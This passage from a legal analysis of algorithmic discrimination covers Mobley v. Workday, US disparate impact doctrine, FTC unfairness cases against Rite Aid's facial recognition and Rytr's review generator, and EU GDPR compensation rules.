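Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". This is true of measured discrimination, which is why Amsterdam needed live applications. The SyRI court, however, could act on the risk of discrimination without measuring it, because the state had withheld the means of checking that risk.

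Even so, SyRI's legal basis had been in force for six years by the time of the ruling. Campaigners could challenge SyRI because it rested on a published statute and each project was announced in the gazette. The childcare model was not public in this way. Parents received a demand for money that did not mention nationality, and the regulator received a false answer when it asked. A court applying the SyRI test would probably have found the childcare system's safeguards inadequate, but someone had to know enough about the system to bring a case.

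A trial like Amsterdam's might have exposed the nationality indicator within months. It would probably not have exposed the all-or-nothing rule, because Amsterdam counted needless investigations but did not track what happened to people afterwards. By that measure, a parent who spent an afternoon looking for receipts and a parent who wrongly lost 12,000 euros would each have counted as one error.

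## Disparate impact law and Mobley v. Workday

Like the test the Dutch regulator applied to childcare benefits, the US doctrine of disparate impact does not depend on intent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the leading American case on hiring software, job applicants are using the doctrine to sue Workday, which sells screening tools to employers. The case began in February 2023, and no judge or jury has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

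### The three steps of a claim

The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. As Manasturean explains in *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, the company had not introduced these requirements to discriminate, but they kept most of its Black employees out of those jobs. The Court held the requirements unlawful because the company could not show that they were related to job performance. In 1991 Congress wrote the test into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on workplace discrimination.

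A claimant starts by identifying a specific practice and showing that it puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage. Courts usually look for a gap too large for chance to explain. If a program selects a share $p_1$ of $n_1$ younger applicants and a share $p_2$ of $n_2$ older ones, and $p$ is the share it selects overall, the gap measured in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

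Courts often treat a result above two or three as evidence that chance is not the cause. Two employers using the CV program might have these results:

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicants selected | 1,260 of 6,000 (21%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Older applicants selected | 720 of 4,000 (18%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 3.7 | 1.2 |

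The large employer satisfies the four-fifths rule of thumb even though chance would hardly ever produce its gap, while the small employer fails the rule with a gap that could easily be luck. Combining a vendor's records can make even trivial gaps statistically significant. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 20% and 19.8% are 3.5 standard deviations apart. Some courts therefore also ask whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice.

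If the claimant shows a disadvantage, the employer has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Employers usually do this with a validation study, which might check whether employees with higher scores do better work. An employer defending the CV program would have to show that its scores are related to job performance, and saving recruiters' time would probably not be enough.

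The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would have served the employer equally well while disadvantaging the protected group less, and that the employer refused to adopt it. Such alternatives are unusually easy to test in software. Someone with access to the CV program could remove the penalty for employment gaps, run the same CVs again, and see whether the program still favours people the employer later rated highly.

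Disparate impact is an outcome standard because a claim succeeds only if the practice has had an effect, and neither good intentions nor a thorough impact assessment cancels that effect. But it is not strict liability, since an employer may keep using a practice it can justify. A single mistake is not enough under Title VII, where disparate impact is measured across groups. The applicant who had been ill would have a stronger claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act if her illness counted as a disability, because that act also covers selection criteria that screen out a single disabled person, unless they are job-related and necessary.

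A plaintiff who wins a disparate impact claim under Title VII can recover lost pay and obtain a court order to change the practice, but Congress allowed punitive damages and damages for emotional distress only for intentional discrimination.

Employers have an easier defence in age cases. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that an employer can defend a practice under that act if it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even when the claimant points to a better alternative. This is closer to a reasonableness standard, and it matters for *Mobley* because the age claim has advanced furthest.

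### The vendor as its customers' agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform and that all of them rejected him. One of the jobs closely matched work he was already doing as a contractor for Hewlett Packard. The rejection for another arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

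Federal law prohibits discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support any theory under which the law covered Workday. Mobley filed a more detailed complaint, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed most of his case to proceed.

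The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company becomes an agent when employers hand over to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the work. A vendor is not an agent if an employer uses its spreadsheet to filter out people over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

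To test Workday's position, Lin posed a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers do not know it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would succeed only if the employer knew. Without agent liability, nobody would be responsible for intentional discrimination in that case.

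Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because alleging that Workday knew about unequal effects is not enough to allege that it intended them. She said Mobley could ask to restore those claims if the evidence showed intent.

Lin found the disparate impact claim plausible mainly because of the number and timing of the rejections. She likened Mobley's experience to that of over a hundred qualified people like him all failing to get work at one employer. That comparison is generous to Mobley. If each application had an independent 5% chance of passing the screening, 100 rejections in a row would happen about once in 170 cases, so his record suggests a common cause. But that cause could be anything in his CV, and one person's rejections cannot show how the software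 treats other people over 40. Lin only had to decide whether discrimination was a reasonable inference from the allegations, whereas proving it requires data on many applicants.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who, since 24 September 2020, applied through Workday's platform and were denied "employment recommendations".

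Workday objected that it makes no recommendations. Lin pointed to Workday's own description of its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn the feature off or ignore it, and applicants differ in their qualifications, but she thought these differences could be considered later. The applicants shared the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages people over 40 and the alleged injury of having to compete on unequal terms, whether or not they would have got the job.

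The order only allowed the claimants to notify other applicants, and identifying those applicants took months. In July 2025 Lin added people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired in 2024. Workday resisted giving the claimants a list of its customers. HR Dive reported in August that Lin had instead told Workday to send a list of employers that had enabled the AI features to an outside administrator, which would check who was eligible. In December she approved the plan for notifying applicants.

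More than 15,000 people have joined. Workday had speculated that the group might number "hundreds of millions", but that can't be a count of people, because fewer than 200 million Americans are over 40. Even if only ten million people were eligible, about one in 670 has joined. Shavell's calculation of incentives depends on the share of victims who recover, and that share would be tiny here if the claim succeeded only for those who joined.

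The claimants' lawyers also made slow progress. In January 2026, two days before their request to certify wider classes was due, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) described evidence that they had been "asleep at the wheel". They had held a customer list since October but had demanded no records from employers, and they had never filed the arguments a magistrate judge requested on Workday's bias tests. Lin cancelled the deadline and asked whether they meant to bring in more lawyers. An outcome standard relies on private claimants to gather the evidence, which in this case covers hundreds of employers.

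### The 2026 rulings

Workday next argued that the age discrimination law allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Two federal appeals courts, covering six states in the Midwest and the South, have taken that view. Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). Workday cited Congress's failed attempts to amend the law to expressly cover applicants, but Lin answered that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments based on congressional inaction. Workday also cited a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' duty to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Lin replied that judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, and that the EEOC had long read the law as protecting applicants.

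In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing called the ruling "not much, carry on", because courts had allowed such claims for years. That understates the risk to the claimants, since the appeals court above Lin could side with the other two. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately. According to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), she reasoned that an early appeal would not bring the case materially closer to its end. The claimants may therefore litigate the age claim for years and then lose it on a point of law.

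In the March ruling, Lin also dismissed the disability claim of Jill Hughes, who has had cancer and has asthma, because the complaint did not explain how the software could disadvantage people with physical disabilities. Bussing doubted that screening tools could detect cancer or asthma. The amended complaint, filed three weeks after the ruling, alleged that the tools can pick up interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment. A tool that screens people out on these grounds has the same fault as the CV program that penalized employment gaps, even if it never identifies anyone as ill.

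On 22 June Lin let the new disability allegations stand because her earlier permission to amend covered them, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She did not decide whether the allegations were true. She also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law a vendor can be liable for its own part in screening applicants, so the claimants do not have to prove that any particular employer broke the law. She excluded a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools on its own job applicants, because the claimants had no permission to add them.

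Workday has since answered the complaint and denied liability. It told HR Dive that its tools leave decisions to people and "are not trained to use — or even identify" characteristics such as race and age. This defense is stronger against a claim of intentional discrimination than against a claim about effects, because a program can disadvantage older people through graduation dates or length of experience.

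On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to reject the wider classes, which cover race, sex, age and disability, and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company as calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says the case concerns three features that two companies built, that were trained on different data, and that each customer configures for itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective.

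Lin has yet to rule, and much depends on whether she treats Workday's screening as one practice or hundreds. If it is one, the claimants can combine applicants from many employers, which gives them statistical power. If each employer's configuration counts separately, thousands of people may have to prove their cases individually. Combining the data could also hurt the claimants, because averages can hide disparities at particular employers, as *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found for individual jobs.

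### Bias tests behind legal privilege

Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and a public "AI Fact Sheet" says it does such testing. The claimants asked for the data, code and results from the tests. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request, ruling that attorney-client privilege protected all of them. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains the reasoning.

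The claimants argued that privilege protects what clients tell their lawyers, not facts or code written by data scientists. Beeler agreed that it does not protect facts, but held that choosing which data to compile and how to analyse them can reveal a lawyer's thinking. According to a sworn statement from Workday's legal department, its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and no regulator had received the results. The claimants also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its tests. Beeler disagreed, because the company had not used the tests in court to show that its tools were fair. On 24 June Lin upheld the decision as "well-reasoned".

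Raw applicant data would not have been privileged, but Workday does not own it, because its contracts say that each customer owns its own content. Workday may release a customer's data under a court order, but Beeler found that this did not give it the control that discovery rules require. The plaintiffs therefore have to request the data from the employers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some employers that received these requests replied that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday.

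Beeler did order Workday to hand over the workforce reports it files with federal agencies, since it uses the same tools in its own hiring. These reports are a poor substitute because the standard annual one counts employees by sex, race and type of job, but omits their age and the applicants whom the software screened out.

The two refusals affect different steps of the claim. Proving a disadvantage requires the employers' data, which the claimants can still obtain, though slowly and at great expense. The bias tests matter more to later steps. They might show that Workday tried a version of the software with a smaller disparity, which would be the most direct evidence of a less discriminatory alternative in the race and sex claims. They might also show what the company knew, which could help revive the intentional discrimination claims, although knowledge alone would not prove intent.

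A regulator enforcing a process standard would ask for a company's tests first, as the UK's data protection regulator asked for Snap's assessments. Under the ruling in *Mobley*, a case about outcomes, the company can instead withhold the record of what it did to prevent the alleged harm. This protection makes companies more willing to look for discrimination, and some that would otherwise not test at all may find faults and correct them. But it also covers a company that finds a fault and leaves it alone, and outsiders cannot tell which companies have corrected their faults.

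Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, calls the ruling a "roadmap". It advises employers to have lawyers choose the data for testing from the beginning, and to keep this testing separate from any they do for regulators. An employer in New York could follow that advice by testing its hiring tool in private and commissioning a public audit only if the results were good. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) instead advises employers to secure contractual rights to their own scoring data and the vendor's bias tests before they buy a tool, because they may have to answer for results they cannot see.

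### California makes testing count

California has given employers a reason to disclose their tests. Rules from the state's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated decisions in employment. They make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to both a discrimination claim and the defence, though they do not require anyone to test. A court can consider how good, how recent and how broad the testing was, what it found, and how the employer responded. Employers must also keep data from their automated systems for four years. The definition of an employer's agent covers companies that screen applicants for the employer, including by software.

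Under California's rules, the court decides how much weight to give an employer's testing, whereas Colorado's repealed duty of care created a presumption in the employer's favour once it had completed the paperwork. If tests showed that the CV program advanced 5% of applicants with long illness gaps and 20% of everyone else, they would count against an employer that changed nothing. They would help an employer that removed the penalty for gaps and tested again, although it would still have to justify any remaining disadvantage.

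An employer that relies on its tests in court will probably have to disclose the data behind them. If it keeps them privileged, plaintiffs may argue that it has no evidence of testing. California's evidence code generally stops courts from drawing conclusions from a claim of privilege, so it is unclear how well that argument would work. The question could come up in *Mobley* because the California claims survived in June, but most of the rejections in the case came before the rules took effect.

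### Earnest and the settlement that required governance

A claim based on outcomes can also lead to process duties. In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms.

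Her office also objected to how the company had built and checked its system. It alleged that Earnest had trained a model on its staff's discretionary decisions, failed to test its models for disparate impact, and automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. No court ruled on these allegations.

Besides the payment, Earnest agreed to adopt written governance for its lending models, including fair lending tests, internal controls and risk assessments, and to report to the attorney general on its compliance. The settlement resembles the repealed Colorado act applied to one firm, except that a regulator had already examined the firm and will read its reports. The settlement does not cap the gap in approval rates between groups. If the new tests show a disparity, the company must address it under its policies and the general law.

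These terms spare a regulator a long trial dispute over business necessity, in which a lender would argue that a college's default rate predicts repayment. They also cover future models that no claimant has yet challenged. They do less for applicants rejected under the old model, who would still have to show what they lost.

### The federal retreat

Massachusetts acted while the federal government was abandoning the doctrine. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability as far as the law allows. That September the EEOC instructed staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began to remove the doctrine from its fair lending rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in federally funded programmes.

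The order's main argument is that the doctrine makes employers treat any difference between groups as presumed discrimination, and so pushes them to balance their numbers by race instead of choosing on merit. Employers do face this pressure, because balancing can be cheaper than a defence. The large employer in the earlier example could close its gap by advancing another 120 older applicants, at far less cost than a validation study and a trial. A related constitutional argument is that if the government may not classify people by race, it should not make private firms watch their racial totals either.

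Defenders reply that the law already limits such balancing. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because the white candidates had done better. The city needed a strong basis in evidence that the exam exposed it to disparate impact liability, and it had none. The usual response to a disparity is to drop or change a criterion, such as the CV program's penalty for employment gaps, for everyone.

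The justification stage also answers much of the objection, since a test that predicts performance can be lawful despite unequal results. But proving this costs money, even for an employer that is in the right. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court kept disparate impact doctrine but required claimants to show that a particular policy caused the disparity.

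For software, the strongest reply is that an intent test like the one in Texas leaves most harm uncovered, because a model trained on past decisions can disadvantage a group without anyone intending or noticing it. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's intent claims in 2024 because his complaint alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, but his disparate impact claims continued. An employer that wants to reward merit should also want to know whether its program is rejecting good applicants for irrelevant reasons, and a disparity is often the first sign.

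An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private suits continue, as Fisher Phillips pointed out when the *Mobley* collective won provisional approval. State agencies can also still bring cases. The order may directly prevent few federal cases over hiring software. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC had not brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI even before the order, although it had filed a brief supporting Mobley. But the EEOC can also investigate an employer and demand its records before anyone sues, which private claimants cannot do. Mobley's lawyers have had to sue first and then pursue employers for their data one by one.

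The retreat goes further in schools, hospitals and welfare programmes that receive federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under the civil rights law covering those programmes, so only the agencies could enforce the rules. If a state used federal money to run a fraud model that flagged one ethnic group twice as often as others, as Amsterdam's model might have, the people flagged would now need a state law or another federal statute to challenge the disparity without proof of intent.

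## Rite Aid's facial recognition and the US unfairness test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices and requires no proof of intent or discrimination. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for consumer protection and competition, can enforce it. In December 2023 the FTC used the ban on unfair practices against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, alleging that its facial recognition system had led employees to accuse innocent shoppers of theft. Rite Aid settled, so no trial tested the allegations, but they show in detail how a reasonableness standard applies to a company that deploys AI.

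### The unfairness test

Congress chose not to list unfair practices because any list would soon have been out of date. In the 1970s the FTC used this freedom to pursue what it saw as violations of "public policy", which alarmed Congress, as an FTC speech later acknowledged. The agency narrowed the idea in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress wrote the resulting test into the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

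- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

In the letter, the FTC (1980) called unjustified consumer injury the act's "primary focus" and ruled out trivial or speculative harm. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a danger to health, and emotional harm is ordinarily not enough. A small harm to many people can be substantial. The English judges in *Bridges*, by contrast, refused to add up the negligible intrusions of police cameras. A significant risk of concrete harm can also be substantial, so the FTC may act before anyone is hurt.

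### The watchlist and the false matches

According to the FTC's complaint (2023), which drew partly on the company's own records, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020, mostly in and around large cities. Employees photographed people they suspected of theft or other crimes, or saved stills of them from security cameras, and added the pictures to a shared database. Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely. The database eventually covered tens of thousands of people.

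Cameras captured shoppers' faces, and software compared them with the database and gave each comparison a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid and its vendors had chosen, employees received an alert on their phones. The alert showed both pictures and an instruction, but generally not the score. The most common instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it.

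The system produced thousands of false matches. Between December 2019 and July 2020 it sent more than 5,000 alerts to stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the matched picture. In one five-day period, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Another picture, from a store in the Bronx, produced more than 1,000 alerts between mid-May and July 2020, nearly 5% of the system's total for that period. Over 99% of that picture's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles.

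The share of alerts that were false is unknown because employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of them. Employees marked thousands of the rest as false, and the implausible locations of some alerts were further evidence of error.

Employees who acted on false alerts followed shoppers, searched them, ordered them to leave before they could buy medicine, accused them of theft in front of their families or colleagues, and called the police. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother said she missed work because her daughter was so distraught. In another case, the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake, so the human check failed even when the mismatch was obvious.

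The burden fell unevenly across neighbourhoods. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. A store in one of those other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system. For example, if the chain had 1,000 stores and used the system in 200, it would be in 120 of the 200 stores in those areas (60%) and 80 of the 800 stores elsewhere (10%). The ratio would be the same for any number of stores.

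The evidence that the software itself made more mistakes with some groups is less direct. Alerts in stores in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often false. The FTC said in its press release that false matches were more likely in those stores. That is a reasonable inference, but Rite Aid had not kept the records needed to check it. Unlike a disparate impact claim, an unfairness claim does not require proof of a gap between groups.

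### A complaint built from missing precautions

The statutory test begins with injury, but the complaint is mostly about what Rite Aid failed to do. The part on its practices runs to 53 numbered paragraphs, and the part on injury to nine. The FTC alleged failures of five kinds:

- **Risk assessment.** After a pilot, an internal presentation in favour of expansion named one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".
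- **Testing.** Rite Aid never asked its first vendor for test results, although the contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identification. It repeated the omission with its second vendor, by which time it knew or should have known about the false matches.
- **Image quality.** Its own rules required even lighting and a face turned to the camera, but employees regularly added dark or blurry pictures.
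- **Training.** Employees were supposed to get an hour or two, and Rite Aid rarely checked that they had. Nobody taught them how to compare faces.
- **Monitoring.** Rite Aid did not track false matches, and it left pictures in the database after they had caused many of them.

The FTC's legal claim was likewise that Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters "without taking reasonable steps" to address the risk of false matches, not that this use is unfair in itself. This wording makes the third condition much easier to meet. If the practice were facial recognition as a whole, the FTC would have to weigh the injuries against everything the system achieved, including any thefts it prevented. If the practice is facial recognition without precautions, the main benefit is the money Rite Aid saved by not testing the system or training employees, and the complaint addresses benefits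 in a single sentence.

The FTC sued Rite Aid in Pennsylvania, where federal courts are bound by the rulings of the Third Circuit appeals court. That court had already accepted similar reasoning about data security in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a case against a hotel group. According to the law firm Wiley's *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority*, the court described a cost-benefit analysis that compares the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security with the cost of better security. This is close to the calculation in Shavell's model, in which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

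### The order

Under the proposed settlement, Rite Aid could not use facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It had to delete the pictures it had collected and any models or algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. The FTC approved the terms 3–0.

Most of the remaining terms are process duties for any automated biometric security system Rite Aid might use later. In its explanation for businesses, the FTC listed a monitoring programme with testing and staff training, and proof of accuracy before the system goes into use. Rite Aid would also have to notify people in writing when it added them to a database or acted against them, and answer their complaints. One duty depends on results, requiring Rite Aid to shut the system down if it had reason to believe that inaccuracies were contributing to a risk of harm.

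The shoppers received no money. The Supreme Court had ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the FTC sued under does not let it obtain refunds or damages for consumers.

Rite Aid's conduct under an earlier order gave some reason to doubt that a process order would change its behaviour. A 2010 FTC order required the company to run a documented information security programme, with an independent assessment every two years. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had given personal data to more than 420 service providers since 2017 and had often checked their security only by phone or left no record of a check. One outside assessor had warned the company by January 2020 that it was not reassessing its providers consistently, and another reported the same problem two years later. The assessments detected the problem, but Rite Aid did not act on them. According to the FTC, Rite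 Aid stopped using facial recognition in 2020 only because it learned that the press was about to report on the practice.

Courts also limit how flexible such orders can be. In 2018 another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, refused to enforce an FTC order that required a medical laboratory, LabMD, to run a reasonable security programme but did not tell it to stop any specific act. The judges objected to the order's "indeterminable standard of reasonableness", according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*. The FTC can therefore judge a company's past conduct by a broad test of reasonableness, but it has an incentive to write its orders as checklists. The Rite Aid checklist will never be tested in practice, because the company went bankrupt and closed its last stores in October 2025.

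### Rytr and the missing victims

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with more than 40 functions. In April 2021 it added one for reviews and testimonials. A user entered a few keywords and chose a tone, and the program wrote the review. According to the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the reviews would almost certainly be false for the users who copied and published them, because the program made up details. The agency found that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews.

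In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold a service for generating reviews, of an unfair practice and of giving others the means to deceive. The vote was three to two. The National Law Review reported that the majority thought the service had almost no legitimate use and that readers could not avoid the harm because they could not tell the generated reviews from real ones. Rytr agreed to a 20-year order that banned it from selling any service for generating reviews.

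The FTC did not identify any published review that Rytr had written. Holyoak (2024) made this her first objection in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, writing, "Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm." Taken literally, that is stricter than the statute, which also covers practices "likely to cause" injury. Her better point was that if injury were likely, the FTC should have been able to find one example, since the tool had been on sale for more than three years. She also thought invented details could help honest users. For example, a draft review of a dog shampoo that mentions shedding might remind the reviewer that her own dog has shed more since she began using it.

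The usage figures for the 24 heaviest users still make misuse likely, but they are weak evidence about other subscribers. The order banned the function altogether, although a monthly limit on reviews would have stopped the heaviest users and left it available to everyone else.

In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside by two votes to none, with Rytr's consent. By then Andrew Ferguson, the other dissenter, was chairman. The positions compare as follows:

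| | Rite Aid, 2023 | Rytr, 2024 majority | Rytr, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial injury | False accusations, searches, expulsions | Likely, from fake reviews | Not adequately alleged, even as likely |
| Could consumers avoid it? | No | No, the reviews looked genuine | Not addressed |
| Do benefits outweigh it? | No | No, almost no legitimate use | The FTC had not shown that they do not |
| Result | Five-year ban, then process duties | 20-year ban on review services | No order |

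In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners treated the lack of injury as a threshold failure that alone defeated the unfairness claim. They also held that the benefits had been ignored, and they rejected the deception claim because the agency had not alleged that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that users were deceiving anyone.

The lack of injury also does not explain the timing, because the evidence was the same in 2024, when three commissioners thought it sufficient. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the FTC to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", and the commissioners who made the change cited the plan. Politics prompted the change, and the lack of injury gave them a strong legal reason for it.

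Proof of even one fake review would have answered the threshold objection, but it probably would not have saved the order. Ferguson (2024) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a tool with lawful uses, like a pencil or a printer, is not illegal just because someone might misuse it. He accepted that a supplier can be liable if it has reason to know that a particular customer will deceive people. The FTC could have tried to argue this about the subscribers with 10,000 reviews.

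Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) takes the reversal to mean that the FTC will require evidence of consumer harm before alleging unfairness. That would bring the test closer to an outcome standard. It would also benefit companies that keep poor records, since Rite Aid's false matches came to light partly because its second vendor's software had a button for reporting them.

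### If Rite Aid had taken every step

If Rite Aid had tested the software, enforced its image rules, trained its staff and tracked false matches, it would probably have won even if employees had still wrongly accused some shoppers. Those shoppers would have suffered the same injuries and been just as unable to avoid them, but the FTC claimed that the company had failed to take reasonable steps.

The answer depends on what "every step" includes. Tracking false matches helps only if someone acts on them. Deleting the Bronx picture after the first dozen false matches would have taken almost no effort and prevented hundreds of alerts, so a company that saw the figures and kept the picture would still have been careless.

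A court could also find that the list was too short. Suppose a careful chain still wrongly ejects 200 shoppers a year, at an average harm of $500 each. A second employee in a central office could compare the pictures before the store receives an alert, which would prevent 150 of those ejections and $75,000 of harm. If this check costs $60,000 a year, leaving it out looks unreasonable under the *Wyndham* calculation, even though the FTC never required it of Rite Aid. If it costs $120,000, the chain has done enough without it, even though it still wrongly ejects 200 people a year.

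The FTC could then argue that using facial recognition on shoppers at all does more harm than good, but that would be much harder to prove. Preventing theft would now count as a benefit to the extent that it kept prices down or stores open, and under the 1980 letter, the company's cost of a remedy would count too. Some of the injury might not count, since humiliation alone is ordinarily not enough. The FTC took a wider view of which injuries count in the LabMD case, but its order failed in court.

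The law on this point is less certain than the number of FTC settlements suggests. According to JD Supra, the Third Circuit held in *Wyndham* that even proof of all three conditions may not be enough for liability, and that the FTC cannot win merely by showing that a company fell short of standards in other companies' settlements. The Rite Aid list therefore shows what the agency expects but does not bind other shops. The blog TeachPrivacy points out that the Eleventh Circuit assumed, without deciding, that negligence can be an unfair practice.

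A wrongly accused shopper would have to sue under state law whether or not Rite Aid had been careful. She might have a claim for false imprisonment if employees detained her, or for defamation if they called her a thief in front of others. If they only asked her to leave, she would probably have no claim, because a shop can generally turn a customer away for any non-discriminatory reason.

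## Compensation for harm in EU law

The shoppers whom Rite Aid's staff wrongly accused received nothing from the FTC's case. In the European Union, a person harmed by an AI system can seek money under two laws. Both require harm, but only Article 82 of the GDPR also requires a broken rule, and she has to show that the violation harmed her. Under the EU's new product liability rules, she has to show that a defective product harmed her, and a broken safety rule helps her prove the defect. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered some of what these two laws leave out, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

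### A breach is not yet a harm

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from a breach of the regulation to compensation from the organisation responsible. Non-material damage includes distress. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, set out the basic conditions for compensation in *Österreichische Post* (2023).

From 2017 the Austrian company Österreichische Post used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings from social and demographic data, and sold address lists for targeted advertising. The algorithm inferred that one man, who had not consented, had a high affinity with a particular party. The company did not share this inference with anyone, but he said that it upset him and made him feel exposed. He asked a Vienna court to stop the processing and award him 1,000 euros. The court ordered the company to stop but awarded him no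 money, because Austrian law compensated emotional harm only above a certain level of seriousness.

The Court of Justice held that a claimant must prove a breach, damage, and a causal link between them. A breach alone does not entitle her to compensation, though a regulator can fine a company for a breach that harmed nobody. The Court rejected Austria's threshold for how serious the damage must be, because different judges would set it at different levels. Even slight damage counts if the claimant proves it. National courts set the amount under their own rules, and the award must cover the damage in full without punishing the company.

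That limit weakens the incentive to take care, because courts cannot raise awards to make up for victims who never sue. Suppose a hiring program unlawfully rejects 100 people, causing each 500 euros of damage, and five of them sue and win. The employer pays 2,500 euros for 50,000 euros of harm, and only a fine can supply the rest of the deterrent.

### Who has to prove what

In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computer system. The attack exposed data on millions of people online, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023). One woman sued the agency because she feared someone would misuse her data. The first Bulgarian court to hear the case rejected her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

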